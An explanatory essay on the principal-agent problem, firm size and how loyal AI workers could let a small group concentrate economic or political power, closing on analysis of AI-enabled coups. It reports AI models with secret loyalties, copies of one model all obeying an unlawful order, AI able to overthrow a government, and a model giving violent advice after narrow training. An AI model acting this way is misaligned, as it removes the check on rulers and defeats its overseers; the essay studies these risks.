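# Concentration of power through AI, and whether AI-run organisations could solve the principal-agent problem

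## The principal-agent problem and how it limits firms and rulers

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent to serve the aims of the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent works. It arises when the agent has other aims and knows things that the principal does not. In *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), which honoured Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström for their work on contracts, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the examples of shareholders and a chief executive, an insurance company and the car owners it covers, and a public authority and its suppliers.

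The principal-agent problem now matters to arguments about artificial intelligence because companies have begun to hand work to AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps. If these systems simply carried out their instructions, one person might run a far larger firm than is possible today, or govern a country without the willing help of soldiers and officials. Some writers expect roughly this. Others expect the problem to return in a new form, or think AI will spread power out by making it easier for many small groups to cooperate. All of them draw on theory that predates modern AI.

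### Hidden action, hidden information and what they cost

In *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) argue that the problem arises only when the agent has both different aims from the principal and private information. An agent who shares the principal's aims does no harm by keeping secrets. If their aims differ but the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that dictates each action and punishes any departure from it. In practice, private information is hard to avoid. Principals usually pick agents for their specialised knowledge, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1968, and so can never fully check them.

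The private information comes in two kinds. With hidden action, the agent does something the principal cannot observe. For example, a driver takes less care once insured, or a manager spends the firm's money on perks instead of research engineers. With hidden information, the agent knows something about the job that the principal does not. For example, a contractor knows the work will be cheap but quotes as if it were expensive. Economists also use the older names "moral hazard" for hidden action and "adverse selection" for hidden information.

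This example of hidden action is based on Laffont and Martimort's model. An agent can work hard or idle. Hard work raises a project's chance of success from 50% to 80%, but takes time and trouble that the agent values at 30. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds. The agent has no savings, so the principal cannot impose a fine, and the lowest possible pay is zero.

If the principal could watch the work, a flat payment of 30 would buy it. Since that is impossible, the principal offers a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. A hard-working agent then expects to come out with 0.8*b* − 30, and an idle one with 0.5*b*. Hard work is worth the agent's while only if

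$$0.8b - 30 \ge 0.5b, \quad \text{that is,} \quad b \ge 30/0.3 = 100.$$

So the bonus has to be 100. An agent who works hard receives it 80% of the time, so the expected payment is 80, while the effort costs the agent 30. The remaining 50 is an agency rent, meaning pay above the cost of the work, which the agent earns because the principal cannot see everything. The rent is 50 because an idle agent would still collect the bonus half the time, and hard work has to leave the agent at least as well off.

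Besides paying the rent, the principal forgoes hard work on some projects where it would be worth more than it costs. Hard work raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. If effort were visible, it would cost the principal 30, so it would be worth buying whenever success is worth at least 100 more than failure. When effort is hidden, it costs 80, and success has to be worth about 267 more. The principal therefore settles for an idle agent on projects where success is worth between 100 and about 267 more than failure.

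Agency cost is everything a principal loses to the problem, through monitoring, incentive pay and work that misses the aim. The term goes back to *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which adds together the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on "bonding" (guarantees of good behaviour) and the loss that remains because the two sides' interests still differ (TheoryHub, *Agency costs*).

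These losses depend on the circumstances. If the agent has savings, the principal can pay 50 for success and take 50 for failure. The expected payment falls to 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30 and the rent is gone. This works only if the agent does not mind risk. Laffont and Martimort show that a cautious agent demands extra pay for bearing it, so the principal still faces a cost. Better measurement also helps. If an idle agent succeeded only 10% of the time instead of 50%, success would be much stronger evidence of effort, and the same formula would give a bonus of about 43 and a rent of about 4. Holmström's "informativeness principle" states more generally that pay should depend on whatever carries information about performance.

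Real jobs are more complicated than a single project that either succeeds or fails. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Holmström's later work covers agents who divide their effort among many tasks, only some of which the principal observes, and team members who free-ride on the efforts of others. Hart started from the fact that no contract can provide for every eventuality. When a contract does not cover a case, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide, so a theory of pay must also address control.

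### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) asks why people set up firms if prices coordinate an economy so well, a question economists had mostly overlooked. Within a firm, a workman moves from one department to another because he is ordered to, not because prices have changed. Coase's answer was that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces a series of these with one, in which the worker agrees to obey an employer's directions within certain limits. That suits work whose details the employer cannot specify in advance.

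Coase also asked why one big firm does not produce everything. His main answer was that management has diminishing returns. As a firm takes on more transactions, each additional one may cost more to organise, and the person in charge makes worse use of people and materials. The firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing on the market or leaving it to another firm.

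Coase names the telephone and the telegraph as inventions that tend to make firms larger by cutting the cost of organising. But he adds in a footnote that most inventions change both this cost and the cost of using markets. If the telephone cuts the cost of using markets by more, firms shrink. The same is true of AI, so Coase's theory alone does not predict whether AI will make firms larger or smaller.

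Coase was also rather vague about why management should have diminishing returns. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, supplied a mechanism, which he called control loss. He started from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments on passing messages down a line of people. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Orders going down a hierarchy and reports coming up it can be distorted in the same way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reprint the central passage, in which Williamson argues that an extra layer does harm both by passing every message through one more person and by giving the people at the top, who were already fully occupied, more to oversee, so that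 they know less about each part.

Williamson stated that control loss occurs even when everyone in the organisation wants the same thing, and that it gets worse when they do not. It is therefore a kind of coordination cost, the cost of making many workers' actions fit together, which includes failures of communication as well as agency costs.

If each of six layers below the top passes on 90% of the intended direction, 53% (0.9⁶) reaches the bottom. Six is a realistic number of layers. Canbäck reported in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a summary of his 2002 doctoral thesis, that no American business at the time had more than ten hierarchical levels or more than a million employees. If each manager supervises ten people, six layers below the top are enough for a million workers on the shop floor.

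In Williamson's model, this leakage limits how large a firm can grow. Each new layer multiplies the wage bill by the number of people a manager supervises, but it multiplies useful output by only that number times the fraction of direction that gets through. The table uses invented figures. Each manager supervises ten people, 90% of the direction gets through each layer, and workers would bring in twice their cost if all of the intended direction reached them. The unit of money is the cost of one worker, including a share of the cost of the managers above.

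| Layers below the top | Workers | Direction that arrives | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | 13,100 | 10,000 | 3,100 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | 118,100 | 100,000 | 18,100 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53% | 1,062,900 | 1,000,000 | 62,900 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 48% | 9,565,900 | 10,000,000 | −434,100 |

The sixth layer still adds to profit, but the seventh turns that profit into a heavy loss. If every layer passed on 100% of the direction it received, revenue and cost would grow in step, and nothing in the model would stop the firm from expanding. Even if each layer passed on only 99%, six layers would preserve 94% of the direction, and it would take 69 layers to lose half of it. People who expect AI workers to transmit instructions almost perfectly are, in effect, making a claim about the share each layer passes on.

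The model makes the strong assumption that losses pile up and nobody further down repairs them, which some economists have disputed. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could let organisations grow without limit, and Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that control loss sets no limit if employees cannot tell when a supervisor is watching. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments on mathematical grounds. They also go further than Williamson, using a simulation to argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. Their dismissal of monitoring seems too quick, because a chief executive can send auditors or visit the factory, and errors caught this way do not compound. The 53% illustrates how fast small losses add up, but it depends on an assumed 90%, and the real figure will be higher in some organisations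 and lower in others.

### Rulers and the people they need

A ruler is also a principal, whose agents include the army, the tax office and the civil service. The ruler depends on soldiers to fight, officials to enforce decrees and taxpayers to pay, and any of them can do less than the ruler wants. Soldiers can deliberately miss, officials can lose paperwork on purpose and taxpayers can hide part of the harvest. As in the bonus example, a ruler who cannot see how hard a general is trying has to reward victory enough to make the effort worthwhile for the general.

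A ruler can imprison or kill agents, which an employer cannot, but it is not clear that this makes them cheap and obedient, even though a large enough fine removed the rent in the example. In the Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson lists a principal's ability to threaten extreme outcomes among the things that make agency relations harder, along with noisy information and agents who can easily coordinate. One plausible reason is that frightened subordinates stop reporting bad news. The economist Kenneth Boulding said in a 1966 lecture, which Williamson used, that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation is, the more likely its leaders are to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

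The agency problems that waste a principal's money also limit the principal's power. When subordinates only partly carry out orders, they weaken a purge as well as a road repair programme, which gives some protection to the people a ruler wants to rob or persecute.

The principal-agent problem hinders a ruler's good policies as well as the bad ones. A reluctant bureaucracy weakens a vaccination campaign as readily as a crackdown, and officials whom nobody can monitor may take bribes. Citizens are also principals, with elected officials as their agents, and here the difficulty of controlling agents helps rulers escape control. So the theory does not imply that making agents easier to control is always worse for the public. The effect depends heavily on whether rulers gain more control over their officials before citizens gain more control over their rulers.

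Subjects who want to resist a ruler face a separate collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from joint effort but each person gains more by leaving it to others. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose that 10,000 taxpayers would each gain 100 from the repeal of a tax, and that joining a tax strike costs each of them 20. If they all join and win, each is 80 better off. But one person's participation might raise the chance of success by only one in ten thousand, which is worth 0.01 to someone who must spend 20 to take part, and those who stay out will benefit from the repeal anyway. If everyone reasons this way, there is no strike. Olson concluded that large groups seldom act together unless individuals are rewarded for taking part or penalised for staying out, and that small groups do so more easily.

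This gives a small ruling group an advantage over a large population, provided that the group can keep its own agents obedient. Soldiers and officials are far fewer than taxpayers and are already organised, and a single regiment's refusal to obey can change the outcome. A ruler's need for agents may therefore be a more serious check than public discontent. The theory cannot settle how much this need has constrained rulers in practice, which is a historical question.

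### AI-run organisations, alignment and power concentration

An AI-run organisation is one in which AI agents do most of the work and most of the management. Writers often describe the extreme case. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. The consulting firm BCG, in *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, describes an "AI-only firm" of highly specialised agents under an AI chief executive, with no human employees, and calls the topic "nascent and conceptual". Researchers have built small versions, such as the software team with a project-manager agent and several coders in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), by Shen, Zhu and colleagues. They apply the term "AI organization" to any group of AI agents that take different roles, communicate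 and work towards a common goal.

The label "AI-native" causes some confusion because business writers mostly use it for human firms that rely heavily on AI tools. Bain's *What Is an AI-Native Enterprise?* describes a company with an in-house software layer that manages agents and tools as company assets and builds human judgment into them. In McKinsey's *The seven operating truths of AI-native companies*, a chief executive describes a partnership between humans and agents, in which people are kept on for scientific judgment and relations with partners. The boss of such a firm still depends on employees who can misunderstand, slack off, quit or refuse. In an AI-run organisation, the only humans left may be the owners or a few directors. No sharp line separates the two kinds of organisation, and a firm could move from one to the other department by department.

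Even an organisation with no human employees has a principal, such as its shareholders or a government, and whether its AI agents serve that principal is an open question. The answer depends on their alignment, the degree to which they pursue the aims that someone meant them to have. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain the difficulty of alignment in Hart's terms. The designer is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and the reward specified in training is an incomplete contract because it cannot cover every situation. The designer therefore cannot be sure what the system ends up optimising. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write computer code with security holes. The model then also advised a user who was having trouble with a spouse to hire an assassin, which nobody had trained it to do.

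In principal-agent terms, alignment addresses the conflict of aims. Oversight, which means checking what an agent does and being able to correct or stop it, addresses hidden action. Even if both succeeded, Williamson's control loss could remain, because instructions could still get garbled as they passed from one AI agent to the next.

The definition of alignment also does not specify whether an AI system should serve the aims of the company that trained it, the business that deploys it, the user who gives the order, or the law. A system that carried out every order of a general planning a coup would be very well aligned with the general. This would solve the principal-agent problem for the general, but everyone else would lose the protection that human soldiers' reluctance to obey such orders used to give them.

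Power concentration means that a small group gains control over decisions that affect everyone, with few able to check it. Size alone is not enough, although large firms often come up in arguments about concentrated power. A junta of ten whose army never refuses an order is a case of power concentration, while a company with a million employees is not if it has to reckon with courts, regulators, competitors and its own staff.

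## The view that AI workers would remove agency costs and make firms far larger

Some writers expect that a company staffed and managed entirely by AI systems that shared the chief executive's aims would avoid most agency costs and could keep growing past the size at which human firms stop. The idea predates the AI systems that now make it seem practical, and early versions concerned copied human minds.

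### Copied minds with tested loyalties

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered "emulations", software that mimics a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. Nobody has built one. Software is cheap to copy, so an employer with one good emulated engineer could have a million. Shulman asked what would happen if related copies were ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and called such a group a superorganism.

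Some of the gains would come from copying workers rather than directly from their loyalty. An employer could save an emulation when it was most fresh and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. The shared aims still matter because the workers must not mind being deleted.

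The principal-agent problem arises when an employer tries to get such workers. The employer could put copies of one candidate through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, inspect the software directly, and then staff the whole organisation from the same saved state. This would reduce the problem of hidden information, because whatever the tests reveal about one copy is true of all the others when they start work. Loyalty might fade with experience, so the employer would replace each copy with a fresh one after a limited time. Employers of human workers can do neither, because interviews reveal a limited amount and an embittered manager can't be returned to the state they were in on their first day.

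Shulman expected competition to spread the arrangement. With free copying, wages would fall to roughly the cost of the hardware, and a family of copies with even a modest advantage could outbid the rest for computers to run on. An earlier essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), includes a scenario in which people upload their minds. Shulman reports Bostrom's warning that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely eliminate happiness and humour. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), he suggested that such minds might be much like slaves, and that selection might favour the ones that like it. Workers who like serving would not need bonuses, so the agency rent would disappear, but the workers would also lose their independence.

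Robin Hanson, who has also written about an economy of emulations, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values would help much less than Shulman supposed. Successful organisms and firms often enforce loyalty within a body or a team but achieve far less of it on a larger scale. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and their values may change in the process. Finding and removing those changes could take a lot of resources. Restarting every copy from one saved state avoids the drift but discards what the copies have learned, since there may be no easy way to merge many adapted minds back into one. The single mind that is best on average may also be much worse at each job than a specialist.

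Hanson added that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could even agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed. He conceded that workers who do similar jobs would probably be copies of one intensively trained mind, and that they would coordinate a bit better as a result, but he saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

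As with emulations, a company that runs a thousand instances of one language model today has a thousand workers that start out identical, and it can restart any of them from the same state. However, the model is not a copy of a human whose character people already know.

### A company whose workers all want what the chief executive wants

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that firms could grow far larger with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do basically anything a person can do. In many industries, large firms are more efficient because they spread fixed costs over more output and gain from network effects. When the workers are human, coordination costs rise with size and eventually cancel these gains. Dai imagined a company whose workers are all AGIs that try to do what the chief executive wants. The company would keep the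 advantages of size but avoid almost all the coordination costs that come from differences in values, including auditing, costly displays of loyalty and the concealment of information from superiors.

The least familiar advantage Dai lists explains why the argument extends beyond single industries. Suppose a steel monopolist can make the steel for one car at a cost of 20, and sells it to a car monopolist that has no other costs. At a price of *P*, the public buys 100 − *P* cars. As separate firms, the steel maker does best by charging 60, and the car maker then does best by charging 80. They sell 20 cars and make a combined profit of 1,200. If they merge, the steel division can supply steel at its cost of 20, and the most profitable price for a car falls to 60. The merged firm sells 40 cars and makes a profit of 1,600, so both the firm and its buyers gain.

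In a merger of human firms, the managers of the steel division may have reasons to exaggerate their costs and haggle over the internal price, which could easily wipe out the extra 400. AI managers with the same aims as the chief executive would report their true costs. Dai concluded that, considering output alone, it might be best for copies of one AGI to control the entire economy.

In a comment on Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for AGI that could be aligned with a particular person, but pointed out that shared aims do not remove the difficulty of communicating. In his experience of large companies, the problem was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Different parts of an organisation also have different skills, which creates inefficiency even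 when everyone is loyal.

Dai answered with a proposal borrowed from Hanson. A company could run each division like a separate firm. Its chief executive would look only for the rare cases where coordination between divisions brings a gain, such as the price of steel in the example. Nobody in the steel division would have to understand the plan for cars, so the merged company would need little more communication than the separate firms did.

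This reply is strong because Dai has assumed away the agency costs that make it hard for human firms to work this way. In human firms, division managers slacken when they no longer keep their division's profits, and head office meddles for reasons of its own. Communication costs alone may therefore not limit how much one owner can control, although they do limit how closely the owner can integrate it. Shah came to think that principal-agent issues were significantly larger than the others. Dai remained somewhat doubtful, citing Hanson's remark that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly.

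Shah and Dai agreed that the argument depends on the kind of AI the company uses. If the company assembles its workforce from many separate services, each optimised for its own task, principal-agent problems will probably arise between them. Shah took this as a limit on the argument, while Dai took it as a reason competition would favour a single AGI.

### Copying managers and merging what they learn

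Dai's workers stay loyal but otherwise behave much like ordinary employees. *What fully automated firms will look like*, which Patel developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, emphasises what else a company could do with software workers. Patel was only 25% sure that its picture was roughly right.

The example is Google, with about 200,000 employees and 30,000 middle managers. An AI chief executive could replace all the managers with copies of itself, which could set the strategy for each product, review every code change and handle all negotiations. Patel writes that such a company would have no principal-agent problem, because every employee would pursue only the company's profit and have the judgment to see what mattered most. The company could also copy whole teams, so a small group that had worked well together could take on a thousand projects at once with the same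 mix of skills.

In Williamson's model of control loss, AI workers would help in two ways. Copies of one mind might misunderstand each other less, which would raise the share of the intended direction that each layer passes on. A manager with more computing power could also oversee more workers, which would reduce the number of layers. Suppose each layer still passes on only 90%, but each manager oversees a hundred workers instead of ten. A million workers then need three layers below the top instead of six, and 73% of the intended direction reaches the bottom instead of 53%. Larger firms could therefore be workable even if AI managers garbled messages as badly as people do.

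Patel's next step, merging, addresses Hanson's objection that nobody could put adapted copies back together. A central AI would send out specialised copies and then absorb what they had learned through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to the numerical weights that store a model's knowledge. Patel expects almost no miscommunication as a result. If this worked, the firm's workers could specialise and gain local expertise while keeping uniform aims.

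Merging is the most speculative part of the essay. *AGIs as collectives*, a 2020 essay on groups of AGIs, also argues that there would be strong incentives to copy one AGI many times, but that the copies would still need norms and structures for sharing information and might come to have different goals. Retraining them as a group could be difficult, because an agent that starts to learn a new skill can get in the way of the others, and the resulting drop in the group's reward trains it to stop. Patel also suggests in a footnote that AI workers might do better to keep exchanging short messages even if they could transmit everything, because limited bandwidth forces the sender to work out what matters.

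Computing power would become the scarce resource. Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year to run its AI chief executive, which could simulate different five-year strategies and examine every technical system in detail. The AI would still have to choose what to examine, because computing power used to read one division's records would not be available for another's. This limit would rise with the budget, unlike the limit on a human chief executive's attention.

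Successful AI firms could also copy themselves. Patel takes up the essayist Gwern Branwen's question of why outstanding corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. Gwern answered that corporations consist of people, who cannot be copied, so a firm cannot reliably reproduce its culture in a new branch or even preserve it in its existing ones. A firm made of software could open a new branch as good as its best existing one.

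Hadfield and Koh make the case more cautiously. They observe that the limits economists have proposed on firms' growth seem intrinsic to humans. People can communicate only so fast, and most dislike work, whereas designers can at least try to build AI agents that have no wish to shirk. Hadfield and Koh also suggest a mechanism of their own, in which AI agents produce training data as they work and the company uses it to improve all of them at once. Costs then fall as the company grows, which favours the company that is already largest.

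These arguments tend to leave out the risk that copies will share the same blind spots. Three independent reviewers who each miss a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time will all miss it in one case in a thousand, but three copies of one reviewer may all miss it in one case in ten. Hadfield and Koh warn that copied agents could make correlated mistakes within and between firms, which they compare to the "flash crash" of 2010, which automated trading probably made worse. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise argues that effective groups rely on specialisation and structured disagreement, and that developers should build devil's advocates into AI systems. A company can do this without giving up common ownership, but it would then look less like the product of a single mind.

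### Local knowledge and the capacity of headquarters

Even a headquarters with perfectly loyal workers has to learn what they know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among people on the spot, such as which lorries are about to make a journey half empty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to this argument when AI can record and centrally process such knowledge. Their model builds on Hart's work on incomplete contracts, and ownership matters in the model because it determines what each party could do if they failed to agree.

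One example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The parties first settle who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what local customers like to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the amount it adds to the group, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join. The managers cannot do business with each other without headquarters.

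Three parties can join in six possible orders. In three of them, a manager joins before headquarters and can count only on what she could earn alone. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in two she joins last. Her reward for extra effort is therefore one half of what the effort is worth when she works alone, plus one sixth of its worth in partnership with headquarters, plus one third of its worth to the full group.

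The outcome depends on two quantities. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs all the cafés together instead of just one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the effort's value in a one-café partnership that the manager could still realise alone. If that value is 1 and the manager owns the café, the parts of her reward that depend on ownership come to 1/6 + α/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to fall back on, but the partnership is worth more, and she gets λ/6. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

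$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\alpha}{2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so whenever this condition holds, central ownership produces more in total.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge to the model by supposing that each café is useless without information that only its manager has and cannot hand over. If headquarters owns both cafés and works with one manager, the second café adds nothing, because the person who knows how to run it is missing. The partnership therefore gains nothing from coordination, but the manager still loses her fallback. It is then always better for managers to own their cafés, however large λ would otherwise be.

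AI makes this information transferable. It can digitise records, extract skills that experienced workers cannot put into words, and find patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper would notice. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that AI can also give local managers knowledge that only headquarters used to have, which may make independent cafés workable where they were not before.

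Headquarters must also be able to use the information. With *N* managers, suppose that it can process only *K* cafés. In the model, central ownership yields the coordination gain for those *K* and no partnership value for the others. The weight on partnership with headquarters becomes (*N* − 1)/(2(*N* + 1)), which is 1/6 when *N* = 2, and the weight on working alone remains one half. If all managers are alike, adding up their incentives shows that central ownership does better if

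$$K\lambda\,\frac{N-1}{2(N+1)} > N\left(\frac{N-1}{2(N+1)} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\right), \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{N+1}{N-1}\right).$$

For a chain of 100 cafés, the table gives the value that λ has to exceed.

| Cafés headquarters can process (*K*) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 6.04 | 8.08 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
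| 100 | 1.0 | 1.51 | 2.02 |

If a manager could realise half of the value alone and headquarters can process ten of the hundred cafés, the condition is met when coordination makes her effort about 15 times as valuable. If headquarters can process all hundred, a gain of 51% is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can win at a lower λ, for example if headquarters' own investments matter a great deal.

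The drop from 15.1 to 1.51 probably exaggerates how suddenly AI would favour centralisation, because the model compares only two extremes. A headquarters that can process information from ten cafés could own those ten and leave ninety to their managers. For each café it owned, λ would only have to exceed about 1.5. *K* would then set the size of the chain, which would grow steadily as AI raised *K*. The model also applies the same λ to every combination of cafés, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption, and nobody has measured λ or α for real industries. The model gives a good reason to expect more centralisation from AI, but not an estimate of how much.

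The model also assumes human managers, who work harder when they own something they can fall back on. An AI manager that worked equally hard whether or not it owned anything would remove this reason for local ownership. The model would then favour independent cafés only because of whatever limits remained on moving and processing information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are more cautious. They argue that AI agents will also meet situations that nobody foresaw, and may need some right to decide for themselves.

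### From many specialised firms to a few broad ones

These arguments mostly concern how large a firm can grow in the business it already has. Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, ask how many businesses it will enter. They built a model to explain internet conglomerates that grew by acquisition. In it, each firm has scarce capabilities that make it competitive in various markets. Firms can merge to combine their capabilities, split up, or acquire capabilities that no firm yet holds. An industry structure is stable when no such move would be profitable.

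Chen and colleagues derive an upper and a lower limit on the size of the largest firm. Both limits jump as different markets come to value more of the same capabilities. Hadfield and Koh apply the model to AI, which could favour larger firms in two ways. An AI system trained for one industry may be useful in another, so that more markets value the same capability. AI may also reduce the organisational cost of keeping very different capabilities in one company. As these effects grew, the economy would at some point switch from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

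Networks often change suddenly like this. For example, a network could link any two of a million firms that have a capability both could use. If the links are random and each firm has half a link on average, the largest connected cluster contains fewer than a hundred firms. At one and a half links per firm, it contains about 58% of them. These figures illustrate only the suddenness, because linked firms would not necessarily merge. But if AI had little effect for a long time on the range of businesses that firms run, that would not be strong evidence that the effect would stay small.

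Hadfield and Koh also caution that a large firm may not have market power, and that market power doesn't always harm consumers. A conglomerate may face a strong rival in each of its markets. In the steel and car example, a merger lowered prices.

### What would still limit a very large firm

Like Coase's telephone, AI could also favour smaller firms by making markets cheaper to use. Dai had earlier suggested that separate AGIs could coordinate cheaply by merging their goals. If AGIs in different companies can do this, or if AI makes Hanson's contracts cheap to write and enforce, there is much less reason to bring everything into one firm. Lower agency costs allow firms to become much larger, but they will do so only if common ownership still works better than a good contract.

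The argument also weakens as a firm approaches the size of the whole economy. In the essay that Patel draws on, Gwern argues that any internal planning system needs an outside measure of success, which profit and loss provide in a market economy. Internal planning can be faster and more efficient for a while, but a firm that mostly trades with itself may gradually lose track of what its customers want. This could happen even if every AI manager were loyal, since they could all sincerely pursue a target that no longer measured anything useful.

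Dai and Shah reached a similar point in their exchange. Shah objected that the divisions of one giant company would no longer compete with outside firms, so the company would no longer learn from seeing who succeeds. Dai replied that each division could keep separate accounts, and that the company could close any division that lost more than it was worth to the rest. Shah had assumed that each division would become the only supplier in its field, leaving the company with nothing to replace it. The accounts would also be less informative if the division traded with other parts of the company at prices the company had set.

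Before Hayek, the economist Ludwig von Mises had argued that without private ownership of the means of production, capital goods have no genuine market prices, so a planner cannot allocate them efficiently. Better computers help less with this problem than with Hayek's, because moving local knowledge to headquarters does not create those prices. Mises's objection counts heavily against Dai's single AGI in control of everything, but it is much weaker against a firm ten or a hundred times the size of today's largest, as long as that firm still has competitors and outside suppliers.

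Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list practical limits, such as the time signals take to travel. A trading program or a drone that has to react within milliseconds cannot wait for instructions from far away, and a rover on Mars has to act without them for minutes. These delays are more of an obstacle to central decisions than to central control. A trading firm can place a copy of its AI next to the exchange and still own it, and the firm loses little by letting the copy decide if it has the same aims as headquarters.

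Another limit is that AI trained on past data may fail in unusual situations, where there is little data. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig thought people still had an advantage in such situations, and in work that depends on dexterity or reading facial expressions. They expected these advantages to shrink as AI improved. Until then, companies would have to keep some people on site and would still incur the agency costs of employing them.

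Law could limit the size of firms even if AI removed every technical obstacle to their growth. Merger control can stop a company from buying its rivals, privacy rules can stop it from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also prefer a human judge. Politics would determine whether these limits last, since they do not depend on what is efficient.

Dai doubted that antitrust laws would last everywhere. Governments have restrained monopolies partly because monopolies waste resources, and that reason would weaken if AI reduced the waste. Some countries might nationalise their productive resources and put them under one AGI serving a supreme leader or a small group, and they could then outcompete countries that refused. Shah thought that antitrust law would probably hold against companies. He questioned whether competition would force countries to follow,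 since a country with a less efficient economy does not go out of business. Dai answered that it would still lose bargaining power and might face military pressure. Shah agreed about the military pressure, and he worried most about a government gaining such a workforce while its people lost effective control over it.

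## The view that AI workers would free a small group from needing anyone's cooperation

If AI workers could spare a chief executive most agency costs, they could do the same for a president or a general. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a handful of people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

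The argument has four premises. Anyone who wants to take or hold power today needs the cooperation of many people. AI could replace those people. The AI workers could be loyal to one person or small group, either openly (singular loyalty) or while appearing to serve someone else (secret loyalty). And a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Forethought, the research organisation behind the report, treats singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access as risk factors for a coup.

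The report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. No such AI existed when the report came out in April 2025. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, said in November 2026 that there was a one in three chance that AI would be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He was talking about AI systems that act against everyone's wishes, but a person who controlled such systems could presumably also use them to overthrow the government.

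### What a plotter needs from other people

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, traces the claim that rulers need cooperation to the philosopher David Hume. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar extends the claim to any large undertaking. Someone who wants to launch a coup or run Amazon has to find many willing helpers, which limits how outlandish the project can be.

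A coup can succeed without the help of most of the population, or even most of the army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided that other forces did not intervene. It says coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A plotter therefore also needs the people who could stop the coup to stay passive.

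AI could remove this obstacle even if each AI worker were as likely to refuse an order as the person it replaced, because copies of the same model might all make the same decision. Suppose a general needs 100 officers to carry out an unlawful order, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that none refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the officers were replaced with 100 copies of one AI model that had the same 5% chance of refusing, and all the copies decided alike, the chance that none refuses would be 95%.

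This assumes that a single refusal stops the plot. That is realistic if one officer can alert the government in time, but less realistic if the general can carry on with the other 99. The table also gives the chance of success for a plot that can survive up to ten refusals.

| Chance that each refuses | Officers, one refusal stops the plot | Officers, plot survives ten refusals | Copies that decide alike |
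|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 58% | 90% |
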